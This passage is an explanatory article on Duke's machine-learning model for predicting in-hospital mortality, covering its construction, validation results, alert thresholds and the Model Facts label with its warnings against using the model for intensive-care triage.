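# Duke's in-hospital mortality prediction model: its validation, its Model Facts label and its use

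## What the model predicts and how it was built

About 2% of patients admitted to US hospitals die there, some after a long illness and weeks or months of preparation, and others after an acute illness that aggressive treatment might have reversed. On its project page, the Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes both groups and argues that hospitals could make better decisions for each if they identified high-risk patients early. A team at Duke University's health system in North Carolina therefore built a machine learning model and published its evaluation in JAMA Network Open in February 2020. For every adult admitted, this 2020 model estimates the probability that the patient will die during that hospital stay. It does not predict the cause of death or deaths after discharge.

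The institute, launched in 2013, is part of Duke's School of Medicine and develops new tools for Duke's own hospitals and clinics. *Accelerating health system innovation* (Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues, 2023) reports that health system executives set four or five priorities a year, frontline staff send in proposals, and ten projects each receive $25,000 to $75,000 and help from a permanent staff of 11. For the mortality model, the institute worked with the health system's Mortality Review Team.

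Mark Sendak, a physician with a first degree in mathematics, led population health and data science at the institute in the year of the study (Duke Today, *Digital Health Innovator Mark Sendak Named STAT Wunderkind*, 2020). Sendak is the last of the paper's 11 authors, a position medical papers usually give to a senior researcher. The preprint (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2019) lists Sendak as an equal contributor with Nathan Brajer, Brian Cozzi and Adrian Hernandez. Sendak has since left Duke and is now chief executive of Vega Health, which licenses clinical AI models to hospitals. Its marketplace started with around a dozen models from the Duke institute, according to Axios' *Durham startup wants to help health care systems navigate AI* (2025).

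### From hospital records to a risk score

*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) starts from 43,180 hospitalizations of 31,003 adults at Duke's academic hospital (Hospital A in the paper) between October 1, 2014 and December 31, 2015. Of these hospitalizations, 1,298 (3.0%) ended in death. The team took the outcome from the discharge field of the record, where "expired" means that the patient died in the hospital. A patient who went home to hospice care and died the next day therefore counts as a survivor. This makes the outcome a slightly awkward target for a tool meant to prompt conversations about end-of-life care, because some patients choose in those conversations to die at home.

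The model draws on 57 items from the electronic health record: 5 demographic items, 33 laboratory tests, 9 vital signs and 10 types of medication. A patient may have several blood pressure readings before admission, so the team summarized each test and vital sign by its minimum, maximum, mean and variance, and each medication by the number of doses given. This produced 195 features, the numbers the model takes as input. Tests and vital signs account for 168 of them and medications for 10. The other 17 must come from the five demographic items, presumably because a categorical item needs one column per category. The team kept all 195 features without trying to remove the less useful ones.

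The model uses only data recorded between the patient's arrival and the order to admit. The team chose that cutoff because a prediction at admission reaches the doctors who will look after the patient for the next several days, and Duke's clinicians wanted more conversations about goals of care early in the stay. The drawback is that the amount of data depends on when an emergency physician places the order. A patient admitted after 20 minutes has much less data on record than one who waited eight hours.

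The team then split the hospitalizations at random, using 75% for training and 25% for testing. In early trials, gradient-boosted trees did better than random forests and regression models, so they built the model with XGBoost, a free software package for gradient boosting.

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. One tree might ask whether the patient's lowest blood pressure was under 90, then whether the patient is over 75, and so on until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that carries a score. A single tree is a crude predictor. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, add up the scores from many of them:

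prediction = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

Here x is one patient's features and each f is a tree. The software adds the trees one at a time during training, choosing each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. The score on a leaf is −G / (H + λ). For a yes-or-no outcome, −G is normally the number of deaths among the patients on that leaf minus the number the model has predicted so far. H measures how uncertain those predictions are, and λ is a penalty that keeps scores small.

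An invented example shows the size of the steps. Suppose 50 patients fall in a leaf, the model so far gives each a 3% risk, and 10 of them died. Those risks add up to 1.5 expected deaths, so −G is 8.5. H is 50 × 0.03 × 0.97, or about 1.5. With λ set to 1, the leaf score is about 3.5. XGBoost then shrinks the score, here to a tenth, and adds it on the log-odds scale, which raises those patients' predicted risk from 3% to about 4.2%. Later trees can raise it further if it is still too low. The small steps make the model less likely to fit quirks of the training data.

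Many patients lack some of the 57 items because doctors don't order every test for everyone. Brajer and colleagues marked missing values as "NA" instead of filling them in with an average or an estimate, as is usual, because they reasoned that the absence of a test is itself informative. Having a blood glucose reading from before admission, for example, may indicate that the patient has diabetes. At each question in a tree, XGBoost tries sending all patients with no value down one branch, then down the other, and keeps whichever fits better as the default. The risk is that missing tests reflect the ordering habits of the doctors at Hospital A in 2014 and 2015, which can differ at another hospital or change over time.

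Boosted trees can rank patients well by risk but still give inaccurate probabilities. The team corrected the raw scores with isotonic regression, which sorts patients by raw score and fits a step function to their observed death rates, so that a higher raw score never gets a lower predicted risk. For example, if 2% of patients with raw scores near 0.05 died, a raw score of 0.05 becomes a predicted risk of 2%.

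To avoid fitting this correction on the same patients as the trees, they divided the training data into ten parts, trained XGBoost on nine and fitted the staircase on the tenth. They did this ten times, using a different part for the staircase each time. A new patient's data goes through all ten pairs of trees and staircase, and the final risk is the average of the ten results. Dividing the deaths in the training data by ten gives only about 100 per staircase, so the averaging probably helps smooth out noise.

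### Why the team used common data

Brajer and colleagues wanted a model that other hospitals could run. Many earlier mortality models covered a single disease or department, and some needed proprietary data or a lot of computing power. They mainly contrast their model with a deep learning model by Rajkomar and colleagues, which used everything in a patient's record. That model reached an AUROC of 0.90, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.89 that the Duke team reported across its own tests. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the deep learning model took more than 200,000 hours of processor time to train, and a hospital would have to convert all its records to a common exchange format to use it.

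The simpler route still requires preparing features by hand, which the Duke team estimated to cost more than $200,000 per application in earlier work. Even for creatinine, a routine kidney test, Sandhu and colleagues found 14 different related names in Duke's records during another project. The institute had already built a shared data pipeline to resolve such problems once for many projects. A hospital without one would have to do this work as well as install the free software.

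The larger trade-off was leaving out medical history from before the current visit. A diagnosis of advanced cancer last year can therefore affect the score only through its effects on current blood tests, vital signs and medications. Leaving out this history allows the model to score patients Duke has never treated. The paper also describes the outputs as accurate for these patients, but they are not among the subgroups it lists, so this remains an assumption.

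It is hard to say how much accuracy the model lost by leaving out patients' earlier illnesses. Brajer and colleagues cite two models that did use them, with AUROCs of 0.857 and 0.883, similar to their own model's. But those models ran on different patients in different hospitals. Training the Duke model with and without this history on the same patients would measure the difference, and the paper has no such comparison. Brajer and colleagues do acknowledge earlier research suggesting that other illnesses add predictive value.

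### Measuring accuracy

Suppose 100 patients enter a hospital and four die there. A model ranks all 100 by risk, and the four who die rank 1st, 4th, 9th and 30th. If the staff act on the ten highest scores, those ten alerts cover three patients who die and seven who survive.

| Measure | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients who died whom the model flagged | 3 of 4, or 75% |
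| Specificity | Share of patients who survived whom the model did not flag | 89 of 96, or 93% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged patients who died | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random patient who died scored higher than a random survivor | 350 of 384 pairs, or 0.91 |
| AUPRC | Precision (another name for PPV) averaged across levels of sensitivity | Average of 1/1, 2/4, 3/9 and 4/30, or 0.49 |

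Sensitivity, specificity and PPV all depend on the score at which staff choose to act. If they act on the top 30 scores instead, sensitivity rises to 100%, but specificity falls to 73% and PPV to 13%. AUROC and AUPRC describe the whole ranking, whatever the threshold. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any death rate, but its AUPRC is roughly the death rate, 0.04 in this example, so an AUPRC of 0.49 is far better than chance.

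PPV also rises and falls with the death rate. If the same four deaths occurred among 200 patients, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, the model would flag about 14 survivors instead of seven. PPV would drop from 30% to 17%, although the model would be no worse at distinguishing patients who die from those who survive.

None of these measures assesses calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed death rates. If the ten flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 30%, the expected number of deaths would be three. Three occurred, so the model would be well calibrated for that group. Halving every prediction would not change the ranking, so AUROC and AUPRC would stay the same, but the expected number of deaths would fall to 1.5, half the number that occurred.

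### The 2018 comparison with physicians

Two years before the paper, the team compared a 50-variable prototype of the model with three physicians (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2018, *Leveraging Machine Learning to Decrease In-Hospital Mortality Rates*). The physicians independently read the admission notes of 20 recent patients, two of whom had died, and sorted the patients into high risk (the top 20%) and low risk. The physicians had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 28%, compared with 50% and 83% for the model.

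With two deaths, sensitivity for any single set of ratings can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one patient accounts for the entire gap between the model and the doctors. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99% for one out of two, and from 16% to 100% for two out of two. The sample is too small to show whether the model or the doctors are better at identifying patients who will die.

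The specificity figures are somewhat more informative because they rest on 18 survivors. The model flagged three of them as high risk, while the physicians' figure is equivalent to flagging about 13. Across all 20 patients, the physicians rated roughly 15 as high risk, although the category was meant for the top fifth, and the model flagged four. Flagging 15 of 20 patients will probably include most of the deaths, so a fairer comparison would have had the model and the physicians flag the same number. The physicians also had only the notes to go on, and agreed with one another only modestly (a kappa of 0.325, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

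The team concluded that the model could help ensure that high-risk patients get priority and could correct physicians' overestimates for low-risk patients. They also drew up possible uses, including guiding bed assignment. The data slightly support the point about overestimates but don't support the claim about high-risk patients, because the model missed one of the two patients who died.

### Four kinds of test

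For the 2020 model the team had far more patients, and they tested it in four ways.

The first test used the random 25% of hospitalizations held back from training. Such a test can detect a model that has memorized its training data but cannot show much else, because the held-out patients were treated at the same hospital, in the same months, by the same doctors. The team also split the data by hospitalization rather than by person, so someone admitted twice could appear in both the training and test data. The review *External validation of multivariable prediction models* excluded studies that relied on random splits, calling the approach a "weak and inefficient design".

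Temporal validation tests the model on later patients from the hospital where it was trained, here admissions to Hospital A from March to August 2018. It can show whether the model became less accurate as treatments, patients and record-keeping changed. Researchers disagree about how strong a test this is. *External validation of multivariable prediction models* counts it as a type of external validation, while *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* ranks it as a weak form of validation.

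External validation, in the stricter sense, requires a hospital that supplied no training data. The team used two community hospitals, B and C, over the same months of 2018. This can show whether the model depends on something peculiar to Hospital A, such as its unusually sick patients or its testing habits. But B and C are a fairly easy test because they belong to the same health system and lie 4 and 30 miles from the academic hospital. Good results there are weak evidence that the model would work at a hospital in another state.

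All three of those tests used stored records, which researchers can clean up beforehand. Duke also ran a silent prospective test at Hospital A from February 14 to April 15, 2019. In a silent test, the model scores current patients as their data arrive, but nobody treating them sees the scores. This can uncover practical failures that stored data hide, such as a laboratory value that arrives too late or under a new name. The scores are hidden because a doctor who saw a high score and saved the patient could make a sound prediction look wrong. According to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is still no agreed standard for running such a test. A silent test also cannot show whether the predictions improve care, because the scores do not affect treatment. Duke later examined that question with a rebuilt successor model.

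## How accurate the model was on stored records and on live patients

The Duke team tested the 2020 model on five groups of patients, and in all five it gave most of the patients who died higher scores than most of those who survived. Brajer and colleagues report these results, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses:

| Test | Hospitalizations | Deaths | Death rate | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
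| Hospital A, 2014–2015, stored records | About 10,800 (25% of 43,180) | 1,298 in all 43,180 | 3.0% in all 43,180 | 0.87 (0.83–0.89) | 0.29 (0.25–0.37) |
| Hospital A, March–August 2018, stored records | 16,122 | 435 | 2.7% | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 0.17 (0.13–0.22) |
| Hospital B, March–August 2018, stored records | 6,586 | 119 | 1.8% | 0.89 (0.86–0.92) | 0.22 (0.14–0.31) |
| Hospital C, March–August 2018, stored records | 4,086 | 84 | 2.1% | 0.84 (0.80–0.89) | 0.13 (0.08–0.21) |
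| Hospital A, February 14–April 15, 2019, live | 5,273 | 84 | 1.6% | 0.86 (0.83–0.90) | 0.14 (0.09–0.21) |

The external tests, at Hospitals B and C, used stored records, and the only live test took place at Hospital A. The prospective and external evaluations mentioned in the paper's title were therefore separate tests.

In every test, the model's AUPRC was at least six times the death rate. Random guessing would give an AUPRC about equal to the death rate, so the model's predictions clearly reflected real differences in risk.

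### The live run

Duke's reporting database updates from the health record at midnight, which takes about four hours. The model ran at 5 am on the patients admitted the day before, so they got a score about 5 to 29 hours after admission, depending on the time they were admitted. The scores went into a database that clinicians did not see, and after two months the team looked up which patients had died.

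The model's "at admission" prediction uses data from before the admission order, but the score can arrive more than a day later. That delay probably matters little for a conversation about goals of care, though it would matter a lot for a patient who is getting worse overnight.

Before the model could run, the team had to match old data field names to new ones and reconcile different software versions on the research computers and the live system. Many fields had changed names since 2014 and 2015, in ways that clinicians using the record would not notice. Renamed fields are a particular hazard for this model because it accepts missing values. If nobody had matched a blood test's new name to its old one, the model could have scored every patient as though no doctor had ordered the test, without producing an error.

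The live AUROC of 0.86 suggests the repairs worked. But the overnight schedule also gave late data several hours to arrive, so the test doesn't show how accurate the model would be if it scored patients as soon as they were admitted.

The death rate in the live test was oddly low. At the 2018 rate, about 142 of the 5,273 hospitalizations would have ended in death, but only 84 did. That gap is too large to be chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. Part of it might come from patients who died before the 5 am run and so had no score, or from patients admitted in the last weeks who were still in the hospital when the team collected outcomes. The paper doesn't describe how the team handled either group.

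### How many alerts staff would see

Brajer and colleagues also worked out how many alerts the model would produce at different thresholds, using the 2014–2015 test data and assuming 100 admissions a day. This is close to the real volume at Hospital A, which averaged about 86 a day during the live test. Four of their 25 thresholds show the range:

| Alert if predicted risk is at least | Sensitivity | PPV | Alerts per day | True alerts per day |
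|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 5% | 39.9 | 2.1 |
| 4% | 61% | 12% | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 44% | 22% | 4.8 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 26% | 41% | 1.5 | 0.6 |

At the 4% threshold, staff would get 11.9 alerts a day, 1.5 for patients who die in the hospital and 10.4 for patients who survive. Staff would therefore review about eight patients for each death the model correctly predicted, and the model would miss 39% of the deaths. The team considered six alerts a day manageable. Reducing alerts to that number requires a threshold of 7.5%, at which the model would miss about half the deaths.

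An alert counts as "true" here if the patient died, whether or not anyone could have prevented the death or improved the patient's last days. Some of the survivors who trigger false alerts are seriously ill and might welcome a conversation about their care.

### PPV and the falling death rate

At a sensitivity of 60%, PPV was 12% in the 2014–2015 test and 8.5% in the live test. PPV falls when deaths become rarer, so the lower death rate in the live test could explain some or all of the drop.

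The paper has no such calculation, but its figures allow a rough one. In terms of odds:

odds that a flagged patient dies = odds that any patient dies × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

If sensitivity and the false-positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model flags) stay fixed, the odds of death among flagged patients fall in proportion to the odds among all patients. When the death rate drops from 3.0% to 1.6%, the overall odds of death fall by 47%. The same fall would take a PPV of 12%, which is odds of 0.136, down to odds of 0.072, or a PPV of 6.7%. The actual PPV was higher, at 8.5%.

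However, the starting death rate is uncertain. In the alert table, 1.5 true alerts at 61% sensitivity imply about 2.4 deaths per 100 admissions, and the other rows give similar rates. The 3.0% figure is for the whole 2014–2015 dataset. A random quarter of that dataset would almost never have a rate as low as 2.4%, and the paper doesn't address the mismatch. With a starting rate of 2.4%, the same arithmetic predicts a PPV of 8.3%, almost exactly what the team observed.

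The live PPV is also imprecise, because it comes from about 50 deaths among roughly 590 flagged patients. Its 95% interval is about 6% to 11%, which includes both predictions. The lower death rate can therefore explain the whole drop in PPV, so the drop is not evidence that the model had become worse.

The figures from Brajer and colleagues imply about 10 false alerts per 100 admissions in the live test, the same as in the alert table, although they expect "a slight increase" on live data. True alerts fall from about 1.5 to 1.0 per 100 admissions, so staff would do the same amount of checking and find fewer patients who die.

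All of these comparisons use the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity in each group. The team could only know that threshold after the patients had died or gone home, but a hospital has to choose one beforehand. The main article doesn't report how many deaths a fixed threshold of 4% would have caught in 2018 or 2019.

### Was performance stable?

Brajer and colleagues conclude that the model's discrimination (its ability to rank patients by risk) remained stable, and suggest that it may therefore need retraining less often. The AUROCs support their conclusion. They stay between 0.84 and 0.89 across five years and three hospitals, and the tests' intervals all overlap with one another.

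AUPRC at Hospital A fell from 0.29 in 2014–2015 to 0.14 in the live test, and the team attributes part of the fall to the lower death rate. But most of the fall came before the live test. By 2018, AUPRC was 0.17, while the death rate had only gone from 3.0% to 2.7%. If AUPRC had fallen in proportion to the death rate, it would have been about 0.26. The confidence intervals for 2014–2015 and 2018 don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. And if the death rate in the 2014–2015 test was really 2.4% rather than 3.0%, deaths had become more common by 2018, which should have raised AUPRC.

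The PPVs show the same thing. At 60% sensitivity, the PPV at Hospital A in 2018 was 9.8%, which is lower than the odds formula gives for a starting death rate of either 3.0% (10.9%) or 2.4% (13.3%).

AUROC can hide this kind of decline because it gives equal weight to every pairing of a patient who died with one who survived, and most survivors are low-risk patients who are easy to rank below those who died. AUPRC depends much more on which patients have the highest predicted risk, and those patients also trigger the alerts. By 2018, the patients ranked highest at Hospital A included more survivors than before.

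I don't think this was steady decay, though, because the model did no worse on live patients in 2019 than on stored records from 2018. AUPRC fell from 0.17 to 0.14 between those two tests, but the death rate also fell by 41%, which is enough to explain the drop. Measured accuracy fell earlier, between the training period and 2018. Changes in treatment or record-keeping could have caused this, or the 2014–2015 result may have overstated the model's accuracy because those test patients came from the same months as the training patients. The paper's data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

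### How the study measures up to current standards

Two checklists for studies like this have appeared since 2020. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out what researchers should report about a prediction model. The Duke team followed the original TRIPOD guideline. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 questions for judging whether a model's reported accuracy is likely to be biased. One is whether the inputs would be available when staff use the model, and the Duke study does well here because it used only data recorded before admission. The study is weaker on sample size, calibration and overlap between training and test patients.

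The live test and the test at Hospital C each had 84 deaths, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 100. With 84 deaths, a measured sensitivity of 60% could easily reflect a true sensitivity of 50% or 70%. The AUROC intervals are narrow enough to rule out a useless model but too wide to rank the hospitals.

A larger gap in the evidence concerns calibration, or how closely predicted death rates match observed ones. The main article plots this only for the 2014–2015 test, where the match was fairly good. The death rate had fallen to 1.6% by the live test. If the predictions had not fallen too, a patient with a stated risk of 10% might really have had a risk of 5%. The team advises each hospital to run its own live test and set its own threshold. This would control the number of alerts, but a doctor who reads the score as a probability could still be misled.

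Moons and colleagues also ask about net benefit, which weighs true alerts against false ones. Brajer and colleagues don't report it, but it can be estimated from the alert table. Acting at a 4% risk implies accepting 24 false alerts for each true one. Per 100 admissions, the model gives 1.5 true alerts and 10.4 false ones, so its net benefit is 1.5 − 10.4/24, or about 1.1. Flagging nobody would give a net benefit of zero, and flagging everybody about −1.6. On the 2014–2015 data, the alerts are therefore worth having if 24 false alerts per true one is acceptable. That might be acceptable if each alert prompts a quick look at the chart, but it is less likely to be if each prompts a full palliative care consultation.

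Brajer and colleagues found that 4.5% of the patients in Hospital A's training set were also in its test set, 1.2% were in Hospital B's test set and 0.4% were in Hospital C's. These percentages are shares of the training group, which was much larger than the test groups. If they refer to all 31,003 patients, about 370 of Hospital B's 5,613 test patients, or nearly 7%, had been in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that this overlap may bias the results. The effect is probably small, since most test patients were new to the model, but the external tests were not fully independent of the training data.

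The model also missed a larger share of deaths among patients with incomplete data. Sensitivity was 33% for patients with missing vital signs, laboratory tests or medication data, compared with 57% for patients with nothing missing. The team describes this as worse performance and connects it to the timing of the admission order. However, specificity was higher in the group with missing data (99% against 94%), which suggests that the model generally gives these patients lower scores. A lower threshold for them might catch some of the missed deaths, but it would also produce more false alerts. According to the main article, accuracy also varied with age, race, sex, and type and source of admission, but those figures are in the supplement.

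Hospitals B and C are near Hospital A and in the same health system, and Brajer and colleagues accept that more distant hospitals need further research. They also present the results as a reason to think that one model could serve a whole health system, a more modest claim that the AUROCs support.

Independent reviewers have found similar weaknesses in other hospital mortality models. *Risk Prediction Models for Hospital Mortality in General Medical Patients* (Hydoub, Walker and colleagues, 2023) examined 15 models and rated all 15 at high risk of bias. Only one had its calibration checked appropriately. The reviewers concluded that hospitals need to validate or recalibrate such models locally before using them to guide care. Duke's model is not among the 15, probably because the review covered only general medical wards and Duke's model covers all adult admissions.

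### Other mortality models and the claim to be first

The Duke model's accuracy was not unusual for its time. Brajer and colleagues cite an earlier score called ALaRMS, which used logistic regression on demographic data and 23 laboratory tests. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on data from 70 US hospitals. A Swiss team later tested ALaRMS independently and built two models from the same inputs, both with AUROCs of 0.91. These results don't establish which model is best because the patients differed, but they suggest that the Duke study's main contribution was the live test.

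Two other US health systems published live tests later in 2020. At NorthShore University HealthSystem in Illinois, Shah, Konchak and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Analytics Prediction Engine (CAPE)*, tested a logistic regression model for hospital death on 11,807 patients, 145 of whom died. Its AUROC was 0.91 on stored records and 0.89 live just before discharge, but only 0.77 live four hours after arrival, probably because the model relied on diagnoses that staff often enter later. In the stored test data, 24% of patients had atrial fibrillation listed as present on admission, compared with 3% in the live data at four hours. The Duke model doesn't use diagnoses, which may be why its AUROC held up, but the overnight wait also made its test easier than NorthShore's.

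In NorthShore's report, Shah and colleagues call their model's calibration satisfactory based on a Hosmer-Lemeshow test with a p-value of 0.04, but a low p-value in that test normally indicates poor calibration.

*Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model* (Major and Aphinyanaphongs, 2020) describes a model at NYU Langone Health in New York that predicted death or entry into hospice within 60 days of admission. The model used the previous year's records, so it could score a typical patient about a minute after admission but could not score patients with no history at NYU. Major and Aphinyanaphongs set the threshold with the aim that three out of four alerts would be correct. Over nine months the model made 41,728 predictions and flagged 104 patients. Of the 77 alerts that came at a suitable time, 50 (65%) were correct.

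That is far above Duke's 8.5%, but NYU reached it by accepting low sensitivity. On stored records, the same threshold caught fewer than 5% of the deaths. NYU also collected live outcomes only for flagged patients, so nobody can calculate how many deaths the model missed in use. Duke followed up everyone it scored, so its live test is more informative about overall accuracy.

In the 2019 preprint, Brajer and colleagues said that to their knowledge their model was the first of its kind to be built into a working health record and tested prospectively. The journal version narrows this to the first machine learning model for in-hospital mortality. Duke published before both NorthShore and NYU, but NorthShore began its live test in May 2018, almost nine months before Duke. Whether NorthShore's test counts against the narrower claim depends on whether logistic regression is machine learning, and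 Moons and colleagues regard any strict line between the two as a false dichotomy.

The journal version also keeps the broader claim that Duke's was the first published prospective validation of any inpatient mortality prediction in a working health record. This looks doubtful, because the paper's reference list includes a 2016 article by Khurana and colleagues, *Real-time automated sampling of electronic medical records predicts hospital mortality*.

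## The Model Facts label and its warnings

Clinicians could harm patients with the 2020 model even if its predictions were accurate. The Duke team therefore wrote a one-page Model Facts label, similar to the one on an over-the-counter medicine, for clinicians who may not know how the model works. The version in the preprint by Brajer and colleagues has six parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Summary | Estimates the chance of death during the stay from data recorded between arrival and admission; developed by the Duke institute in 2018–2019 |
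| Mechanism | Gives a probability from 0% to 100% for adults at the time of admission; XGBoost model trained on Hospital A data from 2014–2015 |
| Validation and performance | AUROC and AUPRC on stored and live data; about six alerts per 100 admissions, one of them true |
| Uses and directions | Identify high-risk patients who might need extra or earlier services; test the model locally first |
| Warnings | Do not use it to triage patients for intensive care or to give low-risk patients less care; stop if staff raise concerns or performance deteriorates |
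| Other information | Publications and related models |

The team left the label's lines for tested use cases, publications and related models blank. The first matters most, because they had only run the model silently and so had no evidence that it improved any decision. Brajer and colleagues planned to use the model first to choose patients for palliative care consultations, and hoped to fill in the blanks as evidence accumulated. Leaving the tested use cases line empty was honest, but "none so far" would have been clearer, since a busy reader could mistake a blank for an unfinished form.

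Another entry that could mislead is the time of prediction, which the label gives as the time of admission without mentioning that scores can arrive more than a day later. The label also omits the model's lower sensitivity for patients with missing data.

### Errors and old data in the performance figures

The preprint's label gives AUPRCs of 0.13 to 0.29 for tests in 2018 at three hospitals, but the 0.29 comes from the 2014–2015 test. The upper end for 2018 should have been 0.22. This is probably a copying error, but it hides the fall in AUPRC at Hospital A, one of the few signs in the study that the model had become less accurate.

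The alert figures also come from the 2014–2015 test, but the label doesn't give their date. They are based on a threshold at which 20% of flagged patients die. The label omits that threshold, a predicted risk of 7.5%, so a hospital could not reproduce the figures from the label alone.

The earlier odds formula gives a PPV of about 12% to 14% at the lower death rate in the 2019 live test. Staff would then find one death in every seven to nine alerts, rather than the one in five they would expect from the label.

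### Why a low score can hide a dangerous condition

The label's most important warning is against using the model to decide who goes to intensive care. The model was trained on data from patients whom Hospital A had treated, so its predictions may already reflect the effect of treatment. The label gives the example of a young patient with a life-threatening wound. Such patients usually survive with standard care, so the model could rate this one as low risk, even though the risk is low only if the hospital provides that care.

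An invented comparison shows what could go wrong if two patients needed the last intensive care bed:

| Patient | Risk of death with intensive care | Risk without it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young trauma patient | 3% | 60% | 57 points |
| Patient with advanced cancer | 30% | 35% | 5 points |

If both kinds of patient normally went to intensive care in the training data, the model's scores would be close to the 3% and 30% in the first column. A hospital that gave the bed to the patient with the higher score would choose the cancer patient, although the trauma patient would benefit far more. To assign the bed well, staff need to know how much intensive care would reduce each patient's risk. The model cannot estimate this because it predicts only one risk per patient, under the care such patients usually received.

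A 2015 study by Caruana and colleagues at Microsoft Research describes a model meant to predict which patients with pneumonia needed a hospital bed and which could recover at home. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) explains that doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that relied on the scores might have given less treatment to patients who were surviving because of that treatment.

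Brajer and colleagues worry that their model could give patients with asthma lower priority for intensive care. The model has no input for asthma or any other diagnosis, so it would have to learn any link between asthma and mortality indirectly, perhaps from vital signs or drugs given in the emergency department. That would make the problem harder to spot than in the pneumonia model, which had asthma as an input. The Duke study also didn't examine how much each input contributed to the predictions.

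The accuracy tests can't reveal this problem. As long as Hospital A keeps saving young trauma patients, low scores for them are correct and improve the model's AUROC. The scores would become wrong if staff withheld treatment because of them. According to the label, nobody has studied how much the scores reflect the treatment patients are likely to receive.

The team's rule is that a high score may prompt a service the patient would otherwise have received later or not at all, but a low score must never deprive a patient of anything that usual care would have provided. The rule is sensible but hard to follow when a service has limited capacity. If a palliative care team can see six new patients a day and gives all six places to patients the model flagged, other patients whose doctors asked for a consultation will have to wait.

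A high score might also lead a doctor to treat a patient less aggressively, in the belief that the patient will die anyway. If the patient then died, the death would seem to confirm the score. Brajer and colleagues warn in their article against using the model to limit care, but the label's examples of inappropriate decisions cover only low-risk patients.

The treatment problem matters less for conversations about goals of care, because the doctor then mainly wants to know who is likely to die despite treatment. Palliative care was therefore a reasonable first use to test.

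### The 2018 plan to guide bed assignment

The team had planned to use the model for almost exactly what the label forbids. In their 2018 abstract, Brajer and colleagues list three workflows. In the first, staff would identify patients already enrolled in hospice care and either redirect them to hospice or admit them under a hospice status. In the second, they would check the diagnosis codes of high-risk patients. In the third, the model would help them choose between an intensive care, intermediate or ordinary ward bed.

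Sendak and colleagues describe the history differently. In their account, the team had already agreed to use the model for goals of care and palliative care when someone asked a "seemingly benign question" about using it for intensive care triage too. The pneumonia study then helped the team see the danger. Sendak and colleagues don't mention that bed assignment had been one of the planned workflows, although all four co-wrote the 2018 abstract.

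Neither publication indicates that Duke ever assigned beds this way. If anything, the earlier plan strengthens the case for the warning, because a doctor on a busy ward could easily make the same mistake as a team that included physicians and statisticians.

### The case for labels

In March 2020, Sendak, Gao, Brajer and Balu argued that the essential information about a model should accompany the model itself. Reporting guidelines already covered what researchers should put in a journal article, but clinicians often use a model without reading the article.

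They also argue that AUC, another name for AUROC, doesn't help a clinician who has just received an alert decide what to do. The mortality label only partly avoids this problem. Two of its three performance lines consist of AUROCs and AUPRCs. The third gives the expected numbers of true and false alerts, which are much more useful to a clinician, but those figures are from 2014–2015.

Sendak and colleagues also think labels should be local. Hospitals already use local data on which antibiotics work against the bacteria in their area, and the researchers want similar data for models. Each hospital that adopts a model would write a new label with its own results, number each version and record the changes. A committee like those that oversee medicines in hospitals would approve both the model and the label.

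The mortality label falls short of this proposal because it has no version number and no field for the hospital where staff will use it. Sendak and colleagues also suggest that clinicians may need to know the demographic makeup of the training and test patients. The label doesn't include this, although the study found that accuracy varied with age, race and sex.

The mortality label instructs hospitals to test the model on live local data before using it and to confirm that they can monitor it afterward. It also advises them to stop using the model if performance deteriorates because patients or data have changed, but it doesn't define how large a decline warrants stopping or who should decide. For example, a hospital could not tell from the label whether the fall in AUPRC at Hospital A by 2018 was large enough to warrant stopping.

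Sendak and colleagues had no data on whether labels change what clinicians understand or do. They acknowledge that the format "requires rigorous testing and evaluation" and did not intend hospitals to adopt it immediately. They cite drug facts boxes as a precedent. These boxes summarize a medicine's benefits and harms, and researchers had tested them in several randomized trials. They also cite research that advises against communicating risk in words alone, and the mortality label contains only text and numbers.

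Brajer's team revised the mortality model's label several times after feedback from colleagues. The team reports that the label and a dashboard of patients' scores helped clinicians understand which decisions the model should support. This impression is the only evidence of the label's effect, and the team gives no measurements to support it.

Sendak and colleagues also left open where clinicians should see a label. It could appear in the health record, a separate application or an online registry. A text message is harder to label, because the recipient may not realize that a model was involved.

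### Which label came first

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation says in *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* that in March 2020 it published the first AI product label in health care. It adds that the first Model Facts label was for Sepsis Watch, Duke's model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Duke's mortality label was published before its sepsis label, though Duke may have drafted a sepsis label earlier for internal use. The mortality label, also headed "Model Facts", appeared in a preprint on June 26, 2019, and the journal article, with its own model fact sheet, followed on February 7, 2020. The sepsis label came out on March 23, 2020. Sendak and colleagues write that they designed the format shortly after the discussion about using the mortality model for triage.

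Brajer and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the mortality label was the first formal effort in health care to put such information on one page. Mitchell and colleagues had proposed a similar idea, "model cards" for machine learning, in 2019, and both Duke articles cite them. Duke contributed a version for clinicians, with directions and warnings about particular medical decisions.

### Federal disclosure rules

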